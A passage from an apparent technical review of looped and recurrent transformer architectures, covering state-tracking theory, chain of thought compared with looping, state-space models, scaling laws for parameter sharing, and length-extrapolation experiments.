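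Merrill and Sabharwal also studied whether a route exists between two points in a network of n points. Their transformer first records which pairs have a direct link, then which have a route of at most two links, then four, and so on. It needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for 128 points, so memory would run out long before depth did.

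Making the network wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input. They then trained ordinary transformers, with separate layers, on 100 million sequences from a close relative of the shuffle (the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce). For each size of network, they recorded the longest sequence that the best training run could track with at least 95% accuracy. Two formulas fitted the results well, where d is the number of layers and w the width:

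d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (at width 512)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (at six layers)

According to these formulas, a network with six layers and a width of 512 can track about 23 steps. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, and doubling the depth raises it to about 55. With 24 layers, it reaches about 310.

This is good evidence that depth matters, but not that recurrence does, since none of the trained networks had a loop. In the theory, the loop's advantage is that the same weights work at every input length, whereas an earlier construction with logarithmic depth needed different weights for each length.

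### Carrying a state from token to token

A network with recurrence over time handles the shuffle by keeping the current arrangement in its state and updating it with each swap, so the same rule works for a sequence of any length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that a simple recurrent network learned the task with a single layer, but transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

Repeating the layers of a transformer does not have quite the same effect. Mozer and colleagues point out that a looped transformer processes all the tokens in parallel in every repetition. If it updates the arrangement one swap at a time, and the arrangement after swap 10 becomes available at layer 20, the arrangement after swap 11 can appear only at a higher layer. Each new swap needs a higher layer until none are left, and extra repetitions only increase the number of swaps the model can track. Combining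 swaps in pairs makes the required depth grow much more slowly, but this works only when the updates can be combined without knowing the current state.

Removing the ceiling requires passing information from a deep layer at one token to a shallow layer at the next. Mozer and colleagues describe several transformers that do this. The feedback transformer passes the information back at every token, while block-recurrent designs pass a state from one chunk of text to the next. This kind of feedback slows training because the network cannot start on a token until it has finished the previous one. An ordinary transformer trains on all the tokens of a text at once. Mozer and colleagues suggest adding the recurrence late in training, or updating the state once per sentence.

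If a model carries a state forward, its designers can use extra computation for more layers or for more steps between words. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that had one "thought token" inserted between successive text tokens, which gave the state another pass through the same layers, with a model that had twice as many layers and no thought tokens. With 16 and 20 layers, the thought token achieved 67% and 81% of the improvement that doubling the layers gave, with about 48% fewer parameters. The whole improvement was only about 0.02 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Both versions were recurrent and the test was general text prediction, so the experiment is weak evidence about state tracking. It does suggest that extra steps can replace much of the extra depth when memory is limited.

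### Writing the steps out

A chain of thought also lets a transformer track the shuffle. The model writes CBADE after the first swap, CBEDA after the second, and so on. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and one swap, so a few layers are enough for each step.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps:

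| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | All regular languages, including the shuffle, and at most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to n |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

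Some of these results assume idealised attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) report that a transformer taking about log n steps stays within TC0, which is a tighter limit. This is because, if each step writes one of two symbols, log₂ n steps can produce only n different texts, and a parallel circuit can check them all at once to find the one the model would write.

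So a chain of thought adds little formal power when it is short but a great deal when it is long. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether a route exists in a network with one-way links needs a number of written steps that grows with the square of the input length. They say that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical.

### Loops compared with chain of thought

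In Xu and Sato's graphs, a chain of thought works through one step at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the graph's size. A looped transformer can carry out all the steps at the same level in one repetition, so the number of repetitions grows with the graph's depth. For example, combining 64 rearrangements in pairs takes 63 combinations but only six levels.

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, the same researchers trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The first is composing 64 elements of a group as hard as the shuffle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

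| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 elements | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding whether two points are connected | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

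On the first task, the looped model's accuracy rose from chance at four repetitions to perfect at six, which is log₂ 64. On arithmetic, four repetitions scored much higher than 64 written chain-of-thought steps. But on connectivity and edit counting, the longest chains of thought scored higher than the looped model at eight repetitions.

A repetition takes more computation than a written step. Six repetitions over 64 tokens require 384 passes of a token through the block, whereas a model that reads 64 tokens and writes 32 needs 96. Xu and Sato argue that a repetition and a written step take a similar amount of time on parallel hardware, and they leave a comparison of FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to future work. Fewer steps therefore mean less waiting here, but not necessarily less computation. Their theory also allows the looped network to grow much larger than the one that writes its steps.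 The training differed too, because the models that wrote their steps learned from worked solutions.

The general theorem uses the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC0 except that the depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ repetitions, looped transformers can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while transformers that use the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Loops therefore have a strict advantage at each level if TCᵏ and TCᵏ⁻¹ differ, which is again an unproved assumption.

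Chain of thought has an advantage when randomness is useful. A model that samples its tokens can run random trials in its text to estimate how many solutions a problem has. Assuming that some problems have fast randomised approximation methods but no equally good deterministic ones, Xu and Sato prove that such a model can approximate some counts that no deterministic looped model can. Researchers know only randomised methods for certain problems, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

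In experiments on colouring graphs, the model with a chain of thought spread its answers more evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped model concentrated on a smaller set. This advantage comes from sampling, not from writing out steps. The theorem does not cover loops that receive random numbers, such as Huginn, which starts from a random state.

### Models that are recurrent but cannot track state

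State-space models such as S4 and Mamba carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next, so they might seem well suited to the shuffle. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that they are within TC0, just like transformers. Their update is

h(i) = A(i) h(i−1) + B(i) x(i)

where h is the state, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. Unlike an LSTM, the model does not apply a non-linear function between one state and the next. Starting from an empty state, three steps therefore expand to

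h(3) = A(3)A(2)B(1)x(1) + A(3)B(2)x(2) + B(3)x(3)

No term here depends on the result of another, so a circuit can compute them all at once. In S4, A is the same at every step. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by its own number. In both cases, constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the products and the sum. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba via the Lens* (2024) reaches the same conclusion under a stricter definition of the circuits.

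Another, more obvious weakness of diagonal matrices is that the product of two of them is the same in either order, while the result of two swaps can depend on which comes first. In experiments, neither S4 nor Mamba learned the shuffle with a fixed number of layers. So a model can be recurrent in form without gaining the ability people usually expect from recurrence.

Merrill and colleagues fixed this with a simple change, letting the whole matrix A depend on the input. Each swap can then have its own matrix, and one layer of the modified model learned the task. But full matrices take a lot of computation, and the researchers left open whether the design would be practical for large language models.

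Grazzi and colleagues found a cheaper repair in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). It applies to models such as DeltaNet, whose matrix has the form

A = I − βkkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector, and β is a number. Both k and β depend on the input. A multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged, so 1 − β is an eigenvalue of A. The usual version keeps β between 0 and 1, so this eigenvalue is never negative.

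If a state has two entries, (a, c), and k = (1, −1)/√2, then setting β = 1 turns both entries into (a + c)/2, and their original order is lost. With β = 2, the eigenvalue is −1 and the entries swap, giving (c, a). A matrix of the same form can swap any two entries of a longer state. Allowing β up to 2 therefore gives the model the operation needed for the shuffle.

Mozer and colleagues note that DeltaNet can still train in parallel after this change. This works because the matrices, like the swaps, can be multiplied in pairs before the state is known. Later designs build on the idea. DeltaProduct applies several such updates per token, which helps when one token stands for a complicated rearrangement. RWKV-7 and PaTH attention also track state in ways that ordinary transformers cannot, and Mozer and colleagues describe them as competitive at large-scale language modelling.

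### The limits of a fixed-size state

In recurrence over time, the fixed size of the state also puts a hard limit on what the network can remember. For example, a state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. A random letter of the alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, so the state can store at most about 13,900 random letters. A network asked to repeat a longer random string must make mistakes.

In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can copy strings of exponential length, because attention gives it access to the original tokens. In their experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently than models with a fixed-size state and generalised better. Pretrained transformers were also much better than pretrained state-space models at copying and at retrieving information from their input. In *RNNs are not Transformers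 (Yet)* (2024), Wen and colleagues likewise name retrieval from the input as the key bottleneck for recurrent networks.

Looped transformers avoid this problem because they keep attention over all the tokens. Another solution is to combine attention layers with recurrent layers. *Olmo Hybrid* illustrates this with a program that updates a few variables over many lines and then uses them to look something up in a long array of bits. A fixed-depth transformer can't keep track of the variables when there are too many lines (if TC0 and NC1 differ), and a recurrent network can't store the array when it gets too long. A model with both attention and suitable recurrent layers can do the whole task.

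### What a network can represent and what it learns

All these theorems are about which weights could exist. Mozer and colleagues stress that proving logarithmic depth is enough does not show that training will find the solution. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, trained networks needed about 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the sequence length, fairly close to the four that the construction needs. But this figure comes from only the best run at each size, so a typical run may do worse.

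Training can also find solutions that do not apply state updates one at a time. Liu and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that shallow transformers learn to replace a long series of updates with a few parallel layers. For some tasks, the number of layers does not need to grow with the length of the sequence. A feedforward network that tracks state correctly may therefore be using a shortcut, and experiments are needed to determine whether that shortcut works on sequences longer than those seen in training.

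Failures can also appear well before the theoretical limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that transformers and state-space models did worse than recurrent networks even on state-tracking problems easier than the shuffle. Mozer and colleagues describe a case from ordinary language, in which a user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The model first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, but then said that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there.

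Research on another model, Gemma 2, suggests that such errors occur because the deep layers settle on the right meaning of "bank", but the shallow layers cannot use that result when they process later words. Newer models make this mistake much less often. The inference has only two steps, so the total number of layers cannot be the problem. Checking whether a feedforward network has enough steps for a task therefore also means checking whether each result becomes available at a layer below the one that needs it.

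## Matching parameters, computation and depth before comparing

When a task needs more sequential steps, either a loop or a deeper stack of layers can supply them. To find out which works better, researchers have to train both and compare each looped model with an unlooped one, and the choice of unlooped model often determines the result.

Consider a transformer with Huginn's layout of two opening, four middle and two closing layers. If the middle layers run four times, its effective depth is 20. An engineer could compare it with any of these unlooped models:

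- Eight layers and the same training text. Both models store the same number of layers, but the looped one executes 2.5 times as many.
- Eight layers and 2.5 times as much text. Now the parameters and the total computation are both about equal.
- Twenty layers and the same text. Depth and computation are about equal, but the unlooped model stores 2.5 times as many layers.

The looped model could beat the eight-layer model trained on the same text and lose to the twenty-layer one, and both results would be correct. The table lists the main kinds of comparison. Its last column describes dense language models, which use all their weights for every token, scored on how well they predict text.

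| Held equal | Question the comparison can answer | Side it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Unique parameters | Do extra passes improve a model that cannot grow? | Looped, because it does more computation |
| Training FLOPs, with any model size allowed | What is the best model that a computing budget can buy? | Unlooped, though two repetitions can come close |
| Effective depth | Can one repeated block replace several separate ones? | Unlooped, because it stores more parameters |
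| Training data | Which design learns more from a limited amount of text? | Looped, if it may use more computation |
| Unique parameters and training FLOPs | Should a model of fixed size spend extra computation on repetitions or on more text? | Unlooped on small budgets, looped on large ones |

### What one repetition is worth

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured the effect of parameter sharing while holding effective depth equal. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight repetitions. Every model executed 20 layers, so the repeated block had eight layers with two repetitions, four with four, and two with eight. Models of the same width therefore used about the same computation per token.

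The researchers used six computing budgets, from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Within a given budget, a wider model has to be trained on less text, so they trained several widths at each budget and compared the designs at their best widths.

They scored the models by validation loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens of some text kept out of training. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. If one model's loss is 0.06 nats lower than another's, it gave the correct token about 6% more probability, on a geometric average.

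The looped models did worse at every budget. They trailed the unlooped ones by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two repetitions, 0.05 to 0.08 with four, and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. To explain these gaps, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training data:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

Here L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens and r is the number of repetitions. N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, including E, the loss that would remain however large the model or training set.

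The expression in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size of an unlooped model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text. It depends on φ, the recurrence-equivalence exponent. If φ were 1, a block that runs four times would count as four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra runs would add computation with no benefit. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

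For a worked case, take a model of width 640 with four repetitions. A layer of width d stores about 12d² parameters, or 4.9 million here. The four layers that run once hold 19.7 million. The four repeated layers hold another 19.7 million, and the input injection adds 0.8 million, which makes 20.5 million. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, the effective count is

19.7 + 1.89 × 20.5 ≈ 58 million

The looped model stores 40 million parameters and performs like a model with 58 million. Training it takes about as much computation per token as training the unlooped model with 20 separate layers, which has 98 million parameters.

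By Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent, a block run four times counts as 1.89 unique blocks. They describe each recurrence as worth roughly half a unique block, which is fair as an average over all four runs. But the first run counts as one block on its own, so the three extra runs add only 0.89 of a block, or about 0.3 each.

The study's best-known comparison uses the same arithmetic at a larger width. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions performs like an unlooped one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with 1 billion. These figures come from the fitted law rather than from measurements of three trained models.

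The researchers also ran one larger check, at about 20 times the top budget of the main study. They trained an unlooped model and one with four repetitions, both of width 2,176, on 47 billion tokens each. The losses were 2.047 and 2.108, respectively. The gap of 0.061 nats is within the range from the smaller runs, so the looped model's disadvantage had not disappeared with scale, although each design had only one run. The exponent also barely changed when the researchers repeated the four smaller budgets with 18 and 24 layers. Over all 240 runs, it was 0.47.

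The looped model's smaller size might still justify its higher loss on a device with little memory. At width 2,176, its weights take up 1.21 gigabytes, compared with 2.55 for the unlooped model.

### Truncated backpropagation and hyperconnections

The exponent applies to a particular way of building and training a loop. Training adjusts the weights by backpropagation, which works backward from the error at the output through every layer application, including every repetition of the loop. Truncated backpropagation goes back through only the last few repetitions, so the earlier ones run forward but provide no direct signal about how to improve the weights. Huginn and several other looped language models use this shortcut to save computation and memory.

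Schwethelm and colleagues backpropagated through only half of the repetitions. This reduced the training computation per token by about 30%, which allowed them to train on about 31% more text. The loss fell because of the extra text and wider models, not because the loop improved. The exponent fell from 0.45 (the baseline at the four smaller budgets) to 0.38, meaning that each repetition contributed less than before. The wider models also require more computation to run after training.

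Whether truncating backpropagation is worthwhile depends on what the engineer is free to change. In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out nearly 600 training runs, varying the number of repetitions separately from the number that backpropagation reaches. They count one unit of computation for running the block forward and two for going back through it. Eight repetitions with backpropagation through all of them therefore take 8 + 2 × 8 = 24 units, while backpropagation through only the last two reduces the total to 8 + 2 × 2 = 12. If the model must have eight repetitions, then according to their fitted law the truncated version reaches the same loss with 34% less training computation, once the engineer has reoptimised the model's size and data.

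The same 12 units of computation are also enough for four repetitions with full backpropagation, since 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. Xiong and colleagues compared this option with more repetitions and truncated backpropagation at five model sizes, training each model on 17.2 billion tokens. Four repetitions with full backpropagation gave a lower loss at every size, by 0.028 nats at the smallest and 0.009 at the largest. An engineer who chooses truncation should therefore also check whether the model needs so many repetitions.

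Hyperconnections, by contrast, raised the exponent to 0.65, so the width-640 model would count as about 68 million parameters instead of 58 million. An ordinary loop passes one vector per token from each repetition to the next. Schwethelm and colleagues replaced it with two parallel vectors and let the model learn how to mix them at every repetition. With four repetitions, this added only 32 mixing weights. With two repetitions, the looped model matched or beat the unlooped one at some budgets. But the unlooped models did not get hyperconnections, which might have improved them too, so the comparison between loops with and without hyperconnections is safer than the one between the improved loops and the unlooped models.

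### When the model cannot grow

When memory limits a model's size, as on a phone, comparing it with a model that has 2.5 times as many parameters is irrelevant. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with a looped transformer whose middle third runs eight times on average.

The first comparison used equal parameters and data. At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored 28.4 on Core, a collection of language benchmarks, and the unlooped model scored 25.5. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, nearly as high as the unlooped model with 1.3 billion. Looping therefore saves memory, but it doesn't save computation, because a model that runs its middle third eight times executes about 3.3 times as many layers as it stores.

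Prairie and colleagues then held parameters and training FLOPs equal, which let the unlooped model spend its spare computation on more text. The loss was lower with looping, but the benchmark scores depended on the budget:

| Model size | Training FLOPs | Core score with the best number of repetitions | Core score without looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 9.0 | 10.5 |
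| 140 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140 million | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140 million | 16 × 10¹⁸ | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140 million | 64 × 10¹⁸ | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 32 × 10¹⁸ | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370 million | 64 × 10¹⁸ | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370 million | 128 × 10¹⁸ | 20.1 | 18.1 |

This is probably because a small model gains less and less from more text. The unlooped 140-million-parameter model at the largest compute budget was trained on about 76 billion tokens, or more than 500 per parameter, by the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token. The Chinchilla scaling study of 2022 estimated that dense models make the best use of computation at about 20 tokens per parameter. So far past that point, another pass through the same layers can improve the model more than additional text.

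For a model of fixed size, Prairie and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions grows as the 0.40 power of the computation budget, and the best number of tokens as the 0.78 power. With ten times the computation, the best choice is therefore about 2.5 times the repetitions and six times the tokens. The fitted law of Xiong and colleagues gives a similar increase in tokens but only about 1.7 times the repetitions. The two groups trained their models differently. Prairie and colleagues used truncated backpropagation and randomly varied the number of repetitions during training.

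Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, also found that looping helps models trained on a large amount of text. They compared models that run every layer twice, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, with unlooped models trained on 160. Halving the training text roughly offsets the computation of the second pass. At sizes from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the looped models reached a given score with fewer training FLOPs. The improvement per FLOP was smaller with four repetitions.

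This does not contradict the finding that unlooped models win at equal computation, because the unlooped models here were over-trained, meaning they read far more text than is efficient for their size. Developers often over-train deliberately, since a small model is cheaper to run. But someone who wanted only the lowest loss for a given training budget could train a larger unlooped model on less text. Ekbote and colleagues also compared looped 300-million-parameter models with an unlooped version that had twice as many separate layers. At similar training FLOPs, the deeper unlooped model predicted text better, even when the looped model used slightly different weights for each repetition. But the deeper model needed 51.4% more parameters, not counting the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors.

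Which layers are best to repeat depends on whether the limit is on parameters or training computation. At a fixed parameter count, Ekbote and colleagues generally got the best results by repeating the whole stack. When training computation was scarce, repeating only a middle block gave more improvement for the computation used. In both cases the gains shrank as repetitions increased, and at 100 million parameters some runs with many repetitions became worse or unstable.

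### Loops with mixture-of-experts layers

A dense looped model can't match an unlooped model in both computation and stored parameters. If it uses computation on a second pass, it has to be narrower or shallower to keep total computation the same, so it stores fewer parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer makes the number of parameters less dependent on computation. It contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts increases the number of stored parameters but hardly changes the computation per token.

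Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, trained dense and mixture-of-experts models, each with either 16 separate layers or eight layers that run twice. All four designs used the same computation per token. From best to worst in test loss, the order was:

1. unlooped mixture of experts
2. looped mixture of experts
3. unlooped dense model
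4. looped dense model

Adding experts can make a looped model outperform an ordinary dense one, but experts help an unlooped model even more. If we compared only the looped model with experts and the ordinary dense model, we would wrongly attribute the experts' improvement to looping.

*SMELT* (2026) also matched the stored parameters and reached a more favourable conclusion. It describes mixture-of-experts models that run the middle half of their layers twice. In one example, the baseline has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer, while the looped version executes 18 layers. The researchers reduced the looped model's width to 1,056 to offset the extra computation, then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to replace the lost parameters. Computation per token ended up 2.9% above the baseline's and total parameters 0.4% above. They also kept the key-value cache, the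 memory that attention needs for earlier tokens, within 4% of the baseline's, although it normally grows with every layer executed.

When the researchers varied the number of repetitions, two repetitions lowered the loss from the baseline's 1.9445 to 1.9257. Three and four helped less, with losses of 1.9385 and 1.9360, because each further repetition forced the model to be narrower. Greater depth alone doesn't explain the improvement, since none of the unlooped models with 9, 15 or 18 layers beat the 12-layer one on the same budget.

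The advantage persisted up to 54 billion parameters. According to scaling laws fitted to each design, looping saved 6.8% to 10.0% of training computation at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 14.7% to 18.0% at 10²¹. The lower figures are uncertain, with one 95% interval running from 1% to 22%.

The apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues comes from the parameter count. Their looped mixture-of-experts model had half as many layers in which to store experts, while *SMELT* added experts until the total parameter counts matched. Schwethelm and colleagues' result for dense models is consistent with both, because a dense model can't recover the parameters it loses by looping without much more computation.

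*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) adds evidence that experts and repetitions work well together. It tested models with one to 16 experts and up to eight repetitions. The gain from repetition eventually levelled off, but with more experts it reached a higher level and continued over more repetitions.

### Disagreements that matching does not remove

The value of the second repetition is still in dispute. Xiong and colleagues adopted the architecture and training recipe of Schwethelm and colleagues, but fitted a different formula, in which the gain from repetition approaches a limit. The table shows how many copies of the repeated block each formula counts when backpropagation covers every repetition:

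| Repetitions | Full credit | Schwethelm and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.89 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.60 | 2.80 |

The two estimates are fairly close at eight repetitions but lead to different advice at two. The repeated block contains about half the parameters in the models Xiong and colleagues trained. By their formula, two repetitions use only about 3% more computation per effective parameter than no looping. If the multiplier were 1.38, the figure would be about 27%.

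Their measurements support the smaller penalty. A looped model with 344 million parameters and two repetitions reached a loss of 2.36, while an unlooped model with 471 million parameters reached 2.37. The looped model used 8% more computation.

Depth may account for part of the difference. The unlooped models of Xiong and colleagues have 8 to 16 layers, so looping makes them deeper. In the study by Schwethelm and colleagues, looped and unlooped models both execute 20 layers. Some of the benefit that the newer formula assigns to repetition might come from executing more layers, whether or not they are repeated.

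The formula with the exponent 0.46 grows without limit as a block is repeated, while the newer one never counts a block as more than about three copies. Xiong and colleagues found that the limited formula made better predictions for held-out repetition counts. Schwethelm and colleagues describe theirs, the unlimited one, as an approximation for the range before the gain levels off, so the disagreement matters mostly for models with many repetitions.

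Researchers also disagree about why experts help. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the router choosing different experts on the second pass, which lets the same layer do a different job. In seven of the eight layers, between 25% and 53% of tokens got two new experts, and between 4% and 14% got the same pair. Picking two of the eight experts at random on each pass would give two new experts 54% of the time and the same pair 4% of the time. The choices therefore differ considerably between passes, but less than random choices would. *SMELT* instead emphasises that the experts overlap substantially between passes and that the second pass mostly strengthens what the first one did. The models differ in size and in the number of experts, so both descriptions could be accurate. Neither observation shows what causes the lower loss.

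It is also unclear whether two repetitions are a natural limit or a limit of current training methods. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a small mixture-of-experts model that ran its six layers three times, with no technique to stabilise training, did worse than the same model with a single pass. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, was 27.61 with three passes and 26.26 with one. Prairie and colleagues found that an older looped design failed to train with eight repetitions until they restricted how strongly each state could feed into the next.

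### Signs of an unfair comparison

The most common problem is crediting the loop with gains that come from extra computation. "Same size" usually means the same number of stored parameters. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that with three to nine repetitions, the looped model uses between 2.49 and 7.05 times the FLOPs of its same-size baseline, both in training and in use. Memory for attention can grow as well. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated that at width 2,176, an 80-gigabyte processor could handle 105 texts of about 4,000 tokens at once with an unlooped model, but only 16 with a looped model that had the same number of parameters and eight repetitions. Readers should look for training FLOPs, FLOPs per generated token and cache size, including in announcements from companies that sell looped models.

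A comparison can also favor the unlooped model because it has more parameters. If the unlooped model has 98 million parameters and the looped one has 40 million, a higher loss for the looped model shows that repetition did not make up for the missing parameters, not that repetition itself does harm.

Poor tuning can hurt either recurrent or feedforward designs. Sesodia and colleagues' model with 32 separate layers would have appeared to perform very badly if the team had not tried a lower learning rate. Looped models can be just as sensitive to the learning rate. In tests by Prairie and colleagues, an ordinary looped model trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, while their stabilised version trained at all five. Schwethelm and colleagues tested eight learning rates for each design and found nearly the same best value, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap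 they report between the designs. They also found that removing input injection raised a looped model's loss from 2.793 to 7.400, so researchers who left it out could have concluded that loops do not work at all.

A single training run is weak evidence for a small difference between models, because the random seed, which sets the initial weights, can change the result. When Schwethelm and colleagues trained their best models with three seeds each, the losses varied by 0.001 to 0.003 nats, far less than the gap of about 0.03 between no looping and two repetitions. Benchmark scores vary more. In Lee and colleagues' six-seed test, the looped mixture-of-experts model averaged 37.1 and the unlooped dense model 36.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the two did not differ meaningfully.

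The number of comparisons can also overstate how often a result has been replicated. *SMELT* reports that the looped model did better in all 96 comparisons on one measure. These comparisons are not independent, because they come from 16 pairs of training runs, each measured six times. Sixteen wins out of 16 would still be good evidence of a general advantage, but the choice of two repetitions over three or four is based on only one run of each.

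Finally, validation loss is a poor substitute for a test of reasoning. It averages over every token in the text, and most tokens need no chain of inference. In the larger check by Schwethelm and colleagues, the looped model's disadvantage varied with the task:

| Measure | Unlooped loss | Looped loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out text | 2.047 | 2.108 | +0.061 |
| Factual questions without a source text | 2.123 | 2.204 | +0.081 |
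| Questions about a given passage | 0.980 | 1.030 | +0.050 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1.494 | 1.522 | +0.028 |
| Simple reasoning tasks, such as looking up variables | 0.802 | 0.797 | −0.005 |

The gap was largest where the model had to recall stored facts and vanished on the simple reasoning tasks. Each model was run only once, so this pattern is only suggestive. In the main study, the differences on arithmetic and reasoning were within the variation between seeds, and the researchers could not fit an exponent for either. Their exponent of 0.46 therefore applies to predicting text. The disadvantage of looping could be smaller for reasoning, and some comparisons at equal computation report that looped models score better on reasoning despite having worse loss.

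## Testing on problems harder than those seen in training

A low average loss on text does not show that a network has learned a procedure that also works on harder problems, so researchers usually test for this with extrapolation. They train a network on small instances of a problem, check that it solves new instances of the same size, and then give it larger ones. A feedforward network still makes one pass on the larger instances. A network with recurrence over depth can run for more steps than it ever did in training, and the test shows whether the extra steps help.

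Prefix sums are the simplest example. The input is a string of bits, and the output at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the output 1, 1, 0, 1. A rule that carries one bit forward works on strings of any length, unlike patterns memorised from 32-bit strings.

### From strings to mazes

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this kind on looped transformers in *Universal Transformers*. Their model applies the same layer repeatedly to every token. They trained it on strings of 40 digits and tested it on strings of 400. It copied 35% of the long strings without error, reversed 46%, and added correctly 2% of the time. An ordinary transformer scored 3%, 6% and 0% on these tasks, and an LSTM scored 9%, 11% and 0%. However, the researchers started the universal transformer's position numbering at random offsets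 during training, and they mention this only for that model. Some of its lead may come from training with larger position numbers.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested recurrence over time on a much larger scale. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the kind of memory needed to process them, with regular languages at the bottom. The team trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best of ten training runs got right:

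| Task | Chance | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a bit string | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Position on a ring after many moves | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Reversing a string | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Repeating a string twice | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Sorting symbols from a small alphabet | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Recurrent networks extrapolated perfectly on tasks where a small state holds everything that matters, but barely at all on tasks that required remembering the whole string. A recurrent network with an added memory tape scored 100% on both reversing and repeating strings, so the plain recurrent network lacked the memory for those tasks.

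*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested recurrence over depth. It compared convolutional networks that repeat a block of four layers with ones that stack separate layers. Each convolutional layer mixes every position with its immediate neighbours. The networks trained on 32-bit prefix sums, 9×9 mazes, and 600,000 chess puzzles that players find easy. The tests used strings of 40 and 44 bits, 13×13 mazes and harder chess puzzles.

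At an equal depth of 44 layers, the loop did slightly better, solving 31% of the 40-bit strings to the feedforward network's 25%. Running the loop for extra iterations raised its score above 90%, while feedforward networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers solved at most 53%. When trained on the longer strings, both designs scored above 99%, so the feedforward networks could do the task but had not learned a solution from shorter strings that carried over to longer ones.

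Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, an overlapping team, then made the tests far harder. Their improved loop has two changes, which the next part explains. These are the highest percentages of fully correct answers at any number of iterations:

| Test | Feedforward | Plain loop | Improved loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit strings | 27.2 | 94.6 | 99.96 |
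| 512-bit strings | 0 | 0 | 97.1 |
| 13×13 mazes | 38.2 | 85.6 | 99.9 |
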